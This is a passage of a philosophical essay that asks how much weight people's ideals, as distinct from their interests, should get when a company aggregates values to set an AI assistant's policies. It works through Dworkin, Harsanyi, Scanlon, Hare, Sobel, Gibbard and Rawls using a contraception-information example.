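Harsanyi wrote that the sadist still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Apart from his sadistic wishes, what he wants counts as much as what anyone else wants.

The main difficulty is that Harsanyi insisted, elsewhere in the same essay, that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for him. By that test, if a calm and well-informed sadist still wants to hurt someone, doing so would be good for the sadist. If the total leaves out that benefit, it no longer measures how well people's lives go, which was supposed to be its purpose. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian whose opposing view Harsanyi cited, accepted that even a sadist's pleasure is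 good in itself and bad only because of what it leads to.

Harsanyi can reply that what is good for a person differs from what others owe him, and that the total was always meant to reflect what others owe him. But he then needs a rule for which preferences others may ignore, and he admitted that he had none. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and he left the problem for another occasion. Without a rule, some preferences are hard to classify. A tenant who wants his landlord to lose money may be envious, or he may think the landlord's wealth is unjust, and he may not know which.

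Political theorists call this practice laundering preferences. An official can keep objectionable preferences from determining the outcome by blocking certain results, as a constitutional right does, or by filtering the preferences that go into the decision. Dworkin chose rights because he thought it practically impossible to tell which preferences lay behind a vote. Goodin defended filtering in his essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986), reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, which defends utilitarianism as a guide for public officials rather than for private life.

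One of Goodin's arguments is that people already launder their own preferences. The same person may want a bypass moved because it would spoil her view, and also want the town to put the road wherever it does least harm. When she has to argue for a route in public, she will tend to state the preference she can defend to her neighbours. An official who then ignores her wish for a view is not overriding her, because she has left it out herself. Chang also quotes Goodin's remark, which bears on Harsanyi's problem, that facts about why people want things are still facts about their utilities, so a utilitarian can consider motives without relying on anything outside utilitarianism.

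A spiteful person can learn to talk about principle. For example, a resident who dislikes a religious minority may object to the traffic around its new temple. Public argument still filters out some spite, because he has to propose a traffic rule that would also apply to the football ground. But it doesn't filter out spite that he can disguise as a general rule.

### Whether these grounds reach kindly ideals

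Goodin's reason for discounting some preferences hardly applies to ideals. When people argue in public, they drop the preferences that sound selfish or cruel and rely on their principles. A woman who wants a distant forest left standing has no reason to hide that preference from her neighbours. If anything, laundering preferences in this way favours ideal claims over some interests.

Harsanyi's argument for discounting preferences is directed at ill will, which most ideals don't involve. He also gave reasons to count benevolent ideals. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argued that people's altruistic desires are genuine, not disguised attempts to make themselves happy. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and any pleasure the parents get is secondary. He added that people want real results in the outside world, not just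 the belief that they have achieved them. On this theory, the desire for strangers to flourish is a preference like any other, so a benevolent ideal counts at full weight.

Harsanyi's argument can be extended to exclude every pure ideal, not just the malicious ones. Goodwill towards a person is normally a wish that her life should go well. If realizing her ideal would not improve her life, goodwill towards her gives nobody a reason to realize it, and Premise 1 would exclude it. The forest might still deserve protection for its own sake or for the sake of those who live in it, but not as a favour to its admirer. Harsanyi could not make this extension because he defined a person's utility by everything she would want on reflection, but someone with a narrower theory of welfare can. The extended argument also works only if goodwill is the only source of claims. Many people would say that respect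 is another, and that ignoring a person's convictions can wrong her even if it does her no harm.

Most of the ninety objectors presumably wish the ten users no harm, and some may object out of concern for them. Harsanyi's own exclusion would remove only objectors who wanted to see the users suffer or be humiliated.

### Urgency

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asked how to compare what different people stand to gain or lose. A subjective standard ranks a benefit only by how much the person wants it. He called any other standard objective. He thought subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive results, and his best-known case is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

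1. The man wants the monument more than he wants enough to eat.
2. On a subjective standard, his claim to help with the monument is therefore at least as strong as his claim to help with getting food would be.
3. But it is not as strong. Other people have much more reason to feed him than to build with him.
4. So the strength of a claim on others depends on its urgency, which preferences alone do not settle.

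Suppose a relief fund can help only one of two people, who earn the same wage. A hungry woman would give ten days' pay for the food she needs, and a man would give fifteen for a load of stone he wants for religious reasons. A subjective standard favours the stone because the man would give more for it. Most people who run relief funds would buy the food, and they wouldn't change their minds if the man became more devout and offered twenty.

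The argument is about helping the man, and it does not show that anyone may stop him from building. In *Rights, Goals and Fairness*, another essay in Nino's collection, Scanlon based much of the case for rights on the fact that people have very different ideas of the good and want the freedom to act on them. The man could therefore have a strong claim that others leave his monument alone, even if his claim that they pay for it is weak. If the fund gives him food and he trades it for stone, the argument does not entitle the fund to take the stone away.

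A critic will say that premise 3 ignores the man's own view of his life. If the monument matters more to him than food, anyone who cares about him should presumably care about it more too, and it seems paternalistic to put food first. Scanlon can accept that the monument is worth more to the man while denying that this determines what the man can ask of other people. His view has something in common with Rawls's idea that citizens are responsible for their own ends.

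A more serious problem is explaining where the standard of urgency comes from. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and may be circular. If food counts as urgent only because people already think that claims to food are stronger, its urgency can't explain why they are stronger. He considered the answer that people construct a standard of urgency in order to argue with one another. People who disagree about the gods can agree that hunger is bad, so relieving hunger can serve as common ground in a way that building the monument can't. This avoids the circularity but makes urgency depend on what people happen to agree about, so the monument might be urgent in a town where everyone worships the same god.

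The distinction between more and less urgent claims also differs from the distinction between interests and ideals. Thomas Nagel compared a bad headache with a strong desire to climb Kilimanjaro. Anyone has a reason to want the headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether the climber reaches the top. Climbing a mountain is a personal project and need not express any ideal. So if Scanlon is right, the monument ranks low because it is optional, like the climb, and not because its purpose is religious. On the Success Theory, the man even has an interest in finishing the monument.

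Still, most pure ideals would rank low by this test, so Scanlon's argument gives some support to reducing their weight. It doesn't support reducing it to zero, since a fund with money left over after feeding everyone might reasonably buy some stone for the monument. Nor does it establish how large the reduction should be. The ten users need information about their own health, which is more urgent than the objectors' wish that strangers not have it. But at any weight above zero, enough objectors would still outweigh the ten. Ruling that out would require showing that no number of less urgent claims can outweigh an urgent one, and the monument example doesn't show this.

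### Hare's fanatic

Hare, by contrast, began with an ideal that almost everyone wants to defeat. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a Nazi who says that Jews ought to be exterminated. As in the debtor example, the Nazi must then agree that he ought to die if he turns out to be a Jew. Hare thought that nearly everyone who really imagined this would withdraw the judgment. The fanatic is the rare person who would keep it and accept his own death for the sake of his ideal.

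In 1963 Hare had no argument that could move the fanatic, and he relied on fanatics being rare. The liberal in *Toleration and Fanaticism* pursues his own ideals but respects those of others. He can at least hope to win over the fanatic's many followers who have never imagined themselves in the victims' place.

Hare's next version appeared in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976), which Sen and Williams reprinted in 1982. By then he regarded an ideal as a kind of desire.

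1. A moral judgment has to be one that the judge would accept whichever person's position he occupied, with that person's desires.
2. So the judge must give equal weight to equally strong desires, no matter who has them.
3. His own ideals are among these desires. As judge he sets them aside, and they come back in only as the desires of one affected person.
4. One person's ideal therefore cannot override the stronger combined desires of everyone else.

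The fanatic's willingness to die shows only that his desire is strong, but that desire would have to outweigh everything his victims stand to lose.

Hare changed the argument again in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, Coetzee (1992) identifies the new element as the claim that knowing another person's preferences entails having the same preferences oneself. A Nazi who fully understood how much his victims wanted to live would therefore want, just as strongly, not to be killed if he were in their place. He would then hold both sets of preferences himself and could settle the conflict between them as he settles conflicts between his own desires.

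Coetzee objects that no one has coherently explained who the person in the victim's place would be. If that person is not really the Nazi, then the wish to live is not really the Nazi's wish, and he still lacks a motive to change his mind. This seems a serious objection to the 1981 version. It is less serious for the 1976 version, at least if that version is meant only to identify the correct judgment and not to make the fanatic accept it.

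### When numbers replace intensity

Hare answered that no real Nazi's desire was intense enough to justify the persecution. This does not address Chang's objection that a large majority can make up for weak desires. The persecutors win whenever their number times the strength of each one's desire exceeds the number of victims times each one's loss.

Suppose that expelling a minority would harm each of its members by 1,000 units, and that 50 million other people each have a desire worth only a hundredth of a unit to see them gone. Those desires add up to 500,000 units, which outweighs the harm to a minority of fewer than 500 people. Nobody in this example is a fanatic, and most of the 50 million would hardly notice if the minority stayed.

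Hare answered cases of this type when writing about sadists. He said that the victim usually suffers more than the sadist gains, that sadists can find other pleasures or a cure, and that indulging them has enormous side effects. Only the last reply helps much here. If five million members of other minorities each lost a fifth of a unit because they feared being next, they would lose a million units in total and the expulsion would fail. But the safety of the 500 would then depend on the fears of people they had never met.

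His more general reply is to separate two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people should follow fairly simple principles that a good upbringing makes painful to break. People choose those principles through critical thinking, which requires time and full information and weights each possible case by its likelihood. Well-brought-up people would refuse to expel the minority without calculating, and a far-fetched case in which the calculation favours expulsion is no reason to bring them up differently. Goodin notes that utilitarians can also accept the unpleasant conclusion and blame the intuition.

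The two-level reply partly succeeds. It gives Hare a reason to teach people never to count hatred of a minority, which in practice means a weight of zero. But the reason holds only if such hatred rarely outweighs the minority's interests, and Chang doubts this, given how violent ethnic hatred can be and how few the victims may be. Critics like Williams also thought the majority's hatred should not count even when it does outweigh those interests, and Hare's critical thinking does not support that conclusion.

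Hare's later theory stops a decision-maker from giving extra weight to her own ideals, but it counts everyone's ideals at full strength, so it is not an argument for giving ideals less weight. A developer who disapproved of contraception could not make the assistant refuse on that ground alone. But she would have to add up the ninety objections, and they would win by 180 to 80.

### What each argument would justify

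| Argument | What it supports if it succeeds | Effect on the ninety objections |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin, first version | Excluding all external preferences, kind or hostile | All drop out |
| Dworkin, second version | Excluding preferences that deny others equal standing | Most stay |
| Harsanyi | Excluding malicious preferences | Most stay |
| Goodin | Excluding what people would not defend in public | Most stay |
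| Scanlon | A lower weight on claims that are not urgent | All count for less |
| Hare, from 1976 | No extra weight for the decision-maker's own ideals | All count in full |

Only Dworkin's first version would remove all ninety, and Hart's criticism weakened that version most. It would also remove any outsiders who think the assistant should answer, and it would keep every ideal about a person's own conduct. Of these arguments, only the extended version of Harsanyi's excludes all pure ideals and nothing else, and it depends on a narrow theory of welfare and on goodwill being the only source of claims.

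However, the narrower arguments can together change the outcome when neither would alone. Suppose thirty of the ninety objectors are malicious and the company removes their objections on Harsanyi's grounds. The other sixty objections add up to 120 units, so they balance the users' 80 at a weight of 2/3 instead of 4/9. If the company also halves the weight of the remaining ideals because they are less urgent, their total falls to 60 and the assistant answers.

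## Arguments for giving ideals full weight

Defenders of full weight think each person should decide for herself which of her concerns other people must take seriously. If the company gives the ninety objections half weight, it makes that decision for the objectors. Defenders also hold that respecting a person includes respecting what she cares about, and some people care more about a forest or a faith than about anything that would improve their own lives.

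### What welfare leaves out

Sobel points out that people have had two reasons for wanting morality to promote welfare. Promoting welfare makes lives go better and, if welfare depends on what people prefer, lets them decide what matters. These reasons would always support the same actions if everything a person cared about were part of her welfare. But if some of her concerns fall outside it, as Sobel's dilemma about welfare suggests they must, promoting her welfare may require acting against her wishes.

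In Sobel's example, a woman would choose saving the rain forest over advancing her career, and others can help with only one. If they count only her welfare, they will help with her career, and her concern for the forest, however strong, will give them no direct reason to save it. Sobel finds it odd to call this acting for her sake.

He compares it to a waiter's mistake. A diner orders a salad, and the waiter asks what she would want if she put her health aside. She says ice cream, so he brings ice cream and insists he only gave her what she said she wanted. The preference was real, but she never agreed that the waiter should act on it.

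The comparison is useful but limited, because the diner ordered the salad for herself. If she had also ordered salad for the next table, the waiter could have ignored that order without wronging her. So the example supports letting people choose among their own concerns when others act on their behalf. It is less helpful for deciding what others owe someone who wants things for strangers, or from them.

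A welfare-only rule also has a strange result for someone alone on a desert island whose choices affect nobody else. Suppose she would rather carve a memorial that no one will see than look after her comfort. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value they produce, normally treat a person's own welfare like anybody else's. If they count only welfare, they must conclude that carving the memorial is wrong. Sobel thinks morality should permit her to do what she most wants, provided she is well informed.

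In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen considered persons from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and held that neither can subsume the other. In a later book that Sobel quotes, Sen described agency achievement as a person's success in pursuing all her considered goals, which need not be for her own well-being. A woman who wants the rain forest to survive succeeds as an agent if it does, though she may be no better off. The distinction doesn't settle how much well-being and agency should each count, and Sen thought well-being matters most in some contexts.

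Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. Such a being would have no interest claims, so a rule that counted only interests would leave it out.

Respect might also require active help. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that a state has an obligation to help its citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, though other considerations can outweigh it. Valdman bases this obligation on respect for persons, not welfare, and rejects Dworkin's view that only preferences about one's own enjoyment deserve political consideration. Valdman contrasts two examples. Mary wants to be a painter, and her wish has an ordinary history, fits the rest of her character and rests on good reasons. Jim prefers detective fiction to biographies, but his preference has the wrong kind of origin,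 fits nothing else about him and has no strong reason behind it.

Jim's taste fails Valdman's test even though it concerns only his own life, while a vegetarian's considered conviction about slaughterhouses could pass. The test therefore gives no reason to discount ideals as a class. It would discount convictions people have absorbed without thinking, along with many ordinary wants.

### The autonomy principle

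Sobel proposes an autonomy principle, under which each informed person should decide where to place the weight she is due, knowing how the procedure will combine her answer with everyone else's. The principle is based partly on his objection that counting every preference as welfare penalizes altruists. For example, Desdemona gets a smaller share of the cake because she is fair-minded.

Sobel argues that Desdemona misunderstood the question. When friends are choosing a film, "I would like us to see this one" can mean either that the speaker thinks they should all see it or that she is voting for it and will accept whatever wins. Desdemona described how she would divide the cake if it were up to her. If she had known that the arbitrator would combine her answer with Iago's, she could honestly have asked for the whole cake, and splitting the difference would have given each of them half.

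A rule that counts only welfare and excludes moral preferences would also give her half. So the objection about altruists doesn't apply to that rule, at least when an altruist cares about people whose welfare the rule already counts. But for the woman who cares about the rain forest for its own sake, the rule counts nothing in place of her preference.

Under the autonomy principle, a person who cares about both a forest and her career could put her weight on either or both, and could hold some concerns back. A climber, for example, may want to reach the summit without anyone feeling obliged to help, and counting that wish as a demand on others would distort it. To limit strategic answers, Sobel suggests that people might veto any of their concerns but not add ones they don't have.

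The principle lets a person choose where her weight goes, but not how much she gets. This gives Sobel an answer to Scanlon's example of the monument builder. If the strength of the man's devotion set the size of his share, he could take too much from everyone else. But if his share is fixed at ten days' pay, others lose nothing when he spends it on stone for the monument instead of food, and they need some other reason to insist that he buy food.

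### Comparing one person's ideals with another's

Sobel leaves open how to weigh one person's forest against another's career. In his lectures *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) examines a well-known method, which is to find the arrangement each person would choose for her own benefit if she didn't know who she would turn out to be. If Jay objects to that arrangement, Ida can reply that he would have agreed to it before knowing who he would be.

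This reply can fail when people have different ideals. Ida wants a big funeral, which she gets under arrangement A but not under B. Jay knows how much she wants it, but he sees no value in a big funeral, even for someone who wants one. Each imagines having an equal chance of being either person.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's value for being Ida | 9 | 5 |
| Ida's value for being Jay | 1 | 3 |
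| **Ida's average** | **5** | **4** |
| Jay's value for being Ida | 5 | 5 |
| Jay's value for being Jay | 1 | 3 |
| **Jay's average** | **3** | **4** |

Ida assigns nine units to her own life under A. Four of them are for the funeral, and Jay leaves those out. Ida would therefore choose A and Jay would choose B, so neither can tell the other "you would have agreed". Gibbard concludes that nobody can infer a person's good directly from preferences, even fully informed ones. As part of deciding how to live together, people have to work out what to count.

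Jay is also a counterexample to Hare's claim that knowing another person's preference means acquiring the same preference for the case where one is in her place. According to Moral Apologetics' summary *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, Gibbard argued that Hare's proof of utilitarianism fails if it has to cover ideals, and Hare admitted that he could not accommodate them.

Some ideals are about how the holder herself should live. Gibbard imagines one person who thrives on controversy and another who thrives on dogma, in a society that can't both give the first free scope and protect the second's sensibilities. If people could agree on what is worth wanting in each position, they could compare the two by imagining an equal chance of being in either. Gibbard thinks a person could reasonably refuse to have his interests count for less than this comparison indicated. This would give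 full weight to ideals about one's own life, but it depends on an agreement that Ida and Jay don't have. Gibbard suggests a society that gives them both good prospects of income and opportunity, and lets Ida have her funeral if she or others will pay for it.

Ideals about the rest of the world may also count in another way. Gibbard distinguishes considerations that matter because of how they relate to a particular person from impersonal goods, which concern no one in particular. The diversity of species might be an impersonal good. If a forest is one too, it has some weight in the decision, but that weight doesn't come from people wanting the forest, so it doesn't grow with the number who want it. To count ninety people's convictions ninety times, one has to treat them as claims on behalf of those ninety people.

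Another of Gibbard's arguments is more favourable to ideals. Suppose each of two fathers can rescue either one of his own children or two of the other man's. If both put their own children first, each has one child saved. If both gave every child equal weight, each would have two saved and so achieve more of what he wanted. Gibbard argues that any arrangement under which people pursue different aims can defeat those aims in this way, and that they should agree on a common scale of goals. A weighted average of everyone's aims can provide one. These aims include everything a person has reason to pursue, so her ideals would keep their importance relative to her interests. How much weight her aims should get relative to another person's remains open.

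Lenman, in a review of *Reconciling Our Aims*, doubts that people need a common set of aims. Troilus and Diomedes both want to win Cressida, and it seems fine for them to compete as long as neither abducts her or kills his rival. Lenman imagines a demon who rigs their choices so that both would do better by sharing an aim, and asks why such a remote possibility should trouble them. This objection is convincing for rivals in love but less so for a shared AI assistant, because its developer has to adopt some standard for everyone.

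### Ten points each

One way to set the size of people's shares is to give everyone an equal budget. Suppose the company gives each of the hundred people in the contraception example ten points to divide among decisions about the assistant. The ten users spend all their points on access, and the ninety objectors spend two points each on a ban. The ban wins by 180 points to 100, though just over 1.1 points from each objector would have been enough. The objectors still have 720 points left for other decisions.

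Under the budget, each objector supports her ideal by giving up two points that she could have spent on something she needs from the assistant. In a survey, she could have disapproved without giving up anything. If each objector decides that the ban is worth only one point, their total falls to 90 and the assistant answers.

This pressure is strongest when everyone belongs to some unpopular minority. Suppose the hundred people form ten groups of ten, and each group needs something that the other ninety people disapprove of. A group that spends all its points, ten per person, on its own need raises 100. If the other ninety spend nothing on their own needs and spread their points evenly over the nine things they disapprove of, each can put 10/9 of a point against this group's need, for a total of 100. That only produces a tie, and it leaves their own needs undefended. But if all ninety concentrate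 on one group, they can raise 900 points against it.

An equal budget doesn't by itself protect a small group, and Sobel never claimed that the autonomy principle would. The principle gives people control over what they put into the count. Sobel distinguishes this from the liberal idea of a private sphere that the count may not override.

### People with few needs

A healthy woman with a good doctor may need very little from the assistant, so she can use all ten of her points to influence how other people use it. A sick man may have to use all of his to get medical questions answered. Her good luck gives her more power over him than he has over her. Counting welfare would avoid this, because she has less at stake.

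Like Scanlon, Sen thought that urgent needs such as food and medical treatment may give people a stronger claim on society than their other goals do. Sobel accepts the force of this point and suggests an amendment, that perhaps basic needs always make demands on others and people decide where to place their weight only beyond those needs. In the budget, this would mean answering urgent medical questions without anyone having to spend points on them. The sick man would then have his ten points for other questions too. If information about contraception is a basic need, the ninety cannot impose the ban, however many points they put on it.

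Sobel adds that this reasoning supports basic needs, not welfare in general. Great coffee makes a coffee lover's life go better, but hardly anyone thinks it is as urgent as food. Someone who counts all interests and no ideals therefore needs a reason other than urgency for ranking one person's coffee above another's ideal of preserving a rain forest. This seems the best argument for giving ideals full weight, because it leaves the strongest interests protected and applies only to the rest.

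It doesn't remove all the inequality, since people also differ in what they need beyond the basics. The company could give larger budgets to people with greater needs, but it would then have to judge each person's needs, which equal budgets were meant to avoid.

### Respecting people without promoting their ideals

Respecting people equally does not require giving equal weight to everything they believe. A judge can hear two litigants with the same care and rule for one of them. Likewise, the company might respect the ninety by listening to them, giving them reasons and leaving them free to persuade others, and still add nothing to the total for their convictions. Lenman reports that Gibbard, following the philosopher William Frankena, thinks respect cannot be the basis of morality, because people must settle what morality requires before they know what treating someone with respect involves.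 If Gibbard is right, Valdman's appeal to respect needs support from a view about what people owe one another.

Harman (2007) argues in *Sacred Mountains and Beloved Fetuses* that loving or worshipping something never gives it moral status. If that is right, a mountain gains no claim of its own from its worshippers, however many they are. Any claim their worship creates must belong to them, and the company still has to decide how much they can ask for the mountain's sake.

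Sobel's best reply is that somebody has to choose which of a person's concerns to count, and that the person is better placed to choose than an official. A company that aggregates users' values doesn't ask whether a user's hobby is worthwhile before counting her interest in it. If it asks whether a forest is worthwhile before counting her concern for it, it applies a test to her ideals that it didn't apply to her hobby.

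A company that excluded all ideals could avoid this complaint, since it wouldn't judge any of them. But it would still rank every person's ideals below her interests, even for people who rank them the other way. That is a reason to let each person decide how to use her own share, but not to let her use it against someone else, as most of the ninety objectors want to do.

### Ideals that deny people weight

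Suppose some people believe members of a minority should have no say, and they use their points to take away the minority's budgets. If the company counted these points, a procedure meant to give everyone equal weight could leave some people with none. The simplest reply is that no one can use points to change anyone's budget. This fits Sobel's principle, under which people never choose how much weight they get, and it resembles Dworkin's second argument against counting preferences that deny equal standing.

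But that limit protects the minority less than it seems to. The same people could leave the minority's budgets alone and spend their own points on making the assistant refuse to help members of the minority find work. Everyone would still have ten points, and the minority would still lose if it was small enough.

An ideal can also lead people to give themselves no weight. Sen describes an idealist who is ready to sacrifice all his own well-being for a cause, and argues that others may not ignore his well-being just because they leave the cause unharmed. Sobel calls this a powerful objection and again replies by appealing to basic needs. Nobody may let the idealist starve, but if he puts his weight on the cause instead of on good coffee, others can reasonably disregard his interest in coffee. But Sobel doubts that a woman makes a fully autonomous choice when she puts no weight on her own needs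 because others have always treated her as second-class, so the company shouldn't treat that choice as her considered use of her share.

### What points may buy

A defender of full weight can accept three limits on the budget. Basic needs stay outside it, nobody can spend points to reduce someone else's standing, and nobody can spend them to control how other adults run their own lives. The last limit rules out the ban on contraception answers even if such information isn't a basic need. The ninety could still spend points on having the assistant refuse to discuss contraception with them, or on having it explain their objections well to anyone who asks. The vegetarian's case is harder because whether a slaughterhouse is only its owner's business depends on whether the animals have claims of their own.

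These limits rest on the urgency of needs, on equality and on personal liberty, not on the idea that ideals deserve full weight, and they apply to interests as well. If the ninety wanted the ban because it would save them money, the limit on controlling other adults' lives would still rule it out. In this respect the limits fit Hart's view of precious liberties.

Giving ideals full weight still makes a difference in choices that fall within the limits. Suppose the company can make only one improvement to the assistant. Forty people would each spend five points on better travel planning for themselves, for a total of 200. Another 150 people would each spend two points on teaching the assistant a dying language that none of them speaks, so that the language survives, for a total of 300. Neither improvement affects anyone's basic needs, standing or private conduct. If ideals get full weight,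 the company adds the language. If they get half weight, the 300 points count as 150 and the company improves travel planning, even though the language's supporters offered more points in total.

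## What political liberalism says about conceptions of the good

Giving people equal budgets of points protects them only if something other than the budget limits what the points can be used for. Political liberals start with such limits. They hold that anyone who uses political power over others must justify it with reasons that citizens with different reasonable conceptions of the good can all accept. A conception of the good is a person's more or less worked-out view, religious or secular, of what is worth pursuing in life. Political liberals ask what such a view can justify before asking how many people hold it or how strongly.

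### Reasons that everyone can accept

John Rawls, the American philosopher who gave political liberalism its best-known form, started from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. People who think carefully and in good faith arrive at different religions and philosophies, and he expected them to keep doing so wherever they are free to think. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could be persons in Rawls's sense, quotes the question he drew from this: what conception of justice could support a just and stable society of free and equal citizens divided by these beliefs? Rawls saw liberalism as a response to the bloodshed of the seventeenth century, when, according to Crooked Timber's *Runciman's Rawls* (2026), people tried to impose their moral vision on one another by violence.

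Rawls argued that citizens should settle fundamental political matters by public reason, which means arguing from values they can share as citizens. They can keep their own doctrines. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because he thinks no one has authority on the subject. Rawls called agreement on one principle for different reasons an overlapping consensus.

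The requirement applies to the constitution and to basic justice, where citizens hold coercive power over one another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls let citizens decide many other questions, such as protecting wilderness areas and funding the arts, by their whole view of what is valuable. The woman who wants a distant forest left standing may therefore vote to protect it because she thinks forests are valuable in themselves, and a majority that agrees with her does not wrong the minority.

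### Primary goods

Citizens who disagree about the good still need some way to tell who is worse off. Rawls thought happiness could not serve, because they would never agree on what makes a life successful. In his essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", which Sen and Williams published in 1982, he proposed comparing people's shares of five kinds of primary goods:

- basic liberties, including freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
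- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation
- the powers of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

Rawls based this list on what citizens need to exercise two capacities, one for cooperating on fair terms and one for forming, revising and pursuing a conception of the good. He did not base it on a survey of what people want. He puts the basic liberties first, so a government may not trade away anyone's liberty of conscience to make others richer.

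### Why a strong desire creates no claim

Rawls then considered the objection that if one person is content with milk, bread and beans, and another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, equal incomes will leave the second much less satisfied. He denied that this gives the second person a claim to more.

1. Citizens can form and revise their ends in the light of the primary goods they can expect.
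2. Society is responsible for securing the liberties, opportunities and a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals are responsible for fitting their aims to that share.
3. Giving extra to someone whose aims cost more than a fair share would take it from people who had adjusted their own.
4. So the strength of a desire does not by itself give anyone a claim on social resources or on the design of public institutions.

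Rawls wrote that desires, "however intense", are not by themselves reasons of justice, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true. His main example was religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people oppose one another's beliefs and practices.

Premise 1 is easier to accept for wine than for religion. A woman who grew up in a faith that requires a costly pilgrimage cannot drop the duty when she sees the price. Rawls replied to objections of this kind that denying people responsibility for their ends treats them as passive carriers of desires. He did not need to claim that she chose her faith, only that others don't owe her the fare. (He set serious illness and disability aside as a separate problem, so the argument does not tell a sick man to want less medicine.)

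Rawls also described the alternative he rejected, using a formula adapted from Arrow: *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*). Here *x* lists a person's circumstances, such as income and rights, *y* lists features of the person, including abilities and final ends, and *w* is overall satisfaction. The function *u* is the same for everyone, so any two lives can be compared. A monk's vows and a banker's salary are both inputs to one scale, on which the monk might score higher if he had the banker's aims. Rawls thought that people who accepted such a scale would have to be ready to abandon any conviction when another would bring more satisfaction. Adding ideals to a total at full weight may therefore take them less seriously than it seems to, because the total counts only the satisfaction each one brings.

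### Why this is not a lower weight

The wine drinker wants something for his own life, so on most theories of welfare he has an interest claim. Rawls gave no weight to the intensity of his desire, or to that of a man who wants stone for a monument. He denied that either kind of claim gains force in matters of justice from how badly someone wants the thing, so he was not ranking interests above ideals. He replaced both with claims to primary goods. In a note, he compared his index of these goods to Scanlon's idea of a standard of urgency that people with diverging preferences could all accept.

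Adjusting the weight given to ideals could not produce the same results. Suppose five users want the assistant to help them plan a fast that their religion requires, and each has a claim of ideal worth 10 units. Ninety-five others consider the fast a superstition and want the assistant to refuse, and each has a claim of ideal worth 1 unit. Assume nobody's welfare is at stake. If ideals have a weight of *w*, the totals are 50*w* for helping and 95*w* for refusing. Refusal wins at every weight above zero, and at zero there is a tie.

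A political liberal can distinguish the five, who want to live by their own faith, from the ninety-five, who want to stop them getting help with it. Refusing to help with the fast is less serious than forbidding it. But if the assistant plans everyone else's meals, leaving out the fast needs a justification, and "it is a superstition" is not one that the five could accept. If someone tried to forbid the fast, liberty of conscience would protect the five however many people opposed them. Rawls wrote that preferences for limiting another person's basic liberties never enter the calculation, and that citizens cannot agree to give up these liberties even if they want to.

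Dworkin's rule against external preferences would also favour the five. But it would exclude heterosexual liberals' support for England's 1967 reform. On Rawls's view their argument counts, because equal liberty is a reason that citizens of any faith can accept.

### The ninety objectors again

If the assistant's answers about contraception are a matter of basic justice, the ninety cannot justify a refusal by saying that contraception is wrong. That judgment depends on a moral doctrine that the ten users can reasonably reject, however many people hold it. The same restriction applies to outsiders who want the assistant to answer because they think life is better without religious rules, since the ninety can reasonably reject that view.

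The ninety might also argue that the assistant gets dosages wrong, or that children receive answers meant for adults. Any citizen can assess these reasons, which would deserve the same hearing if only one person raised them.

So far, the assistant answers both under Rawls's view and under a weight of zero on ideals. The results differ if each objector feels one unit of distress. A planner who counts all welfare and no ideals would then have to refuse, because the distress would outweigh the ten's interests by 90 to 80. Under Rawls's view the distress changes nothing, because a citizen's claims are to primary goods, and a share of primary goods does not measure how she feels. His view therefore protects the ten more reliably but ignores some real suffering, which anyone who thinks suffering counts whatever its source will see as a defect.

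Whether the answers are a matter of basic justice is debatable. Access to information bears on freedom of thought, and control over pregnancy bears on women's equal opportunity, so there is a strong case that both are. The choice between improving travel planning and supporting a dying language affects neither freedom of thought nor equal opportunity, so political liberals could leave it to a vote, in which supporters of the language may give their ideal full weight.

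### Whether the restriction is fair

Some critics say that public reason favours secular liberals. A believer may hold that she ought to follow God's law in every part of her life, including politics. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued that asking her to set her faith aside when she argues about justice means asking her to go against it. A secular citizen seldom faces such a demand.

Rawls could reply that the same restriction applies to secular doctrines that are also controversial, such as utilitarianism and the ideal of a self-directed life. He later allowed citizens to argue from religion in public as long as they also gave public reasons in due course, a condition he thought Martin Luther King could meet. The rule is therefore the same for everyone, but it may still be harder for some people to follow. "People should make their own choices about sex" sounds neutral to developers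 who already believe it, and if everyone on a team does, they may never notice that it needs defending.

Critics also object that political liberals say they owe justification only to reasonable people, then define "reasonable" to suit themselves. Schuster and Kilov, in their critique of alignment methods, count a moral worldview as reasonable if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought and tolerance. This excludes people who reject tolerance from the group whose agreement matters, which makes agreement on tolerance easy to reach. The definition also affects the choice of training data. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns values from people's behaviour should leave out those who are "unreasonable (fundamentalists)".

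Critics are right that the theory is not neutral between tolerance and intolerance. Rawls acknowledged that his scheme works only if citizens accept, at least implicitly, an ideal of the person as free, equal and responsible for her ends. That is a moral premise, and public reason offers no proof of it to someone who denies it. But someone who is unreasonable in this sense keeps her rights, and she can still be reasonable about most things. The ninety are reasonable in thinking contraception wrong, and become unreasonable only if they want to use political power to impose that judgment on people who reasonably disagree.

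### Whether a state may promote the good

Perfectionists deny that governments must stay out of questions about the good. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and that a government may help them do so, for example by subsidizing theatres or discouraging gambling. Raz still opposed using the criminal law against harmless immorality, because coercion damages autonomy. Steven Wall, in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998), also argued that a state committed to autonomy may favour some ways of life over others.

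Some people would think it reasonable for a company to design its assistant to suggest a music lesson to a bored user before a casino. A political liberal would ask who decided that music is better, and would object to steering adults by a standard they may reject. This objection is stronger when the steering is hidden, and weak when the suggestion is open and the user can ignore it or switch it off.

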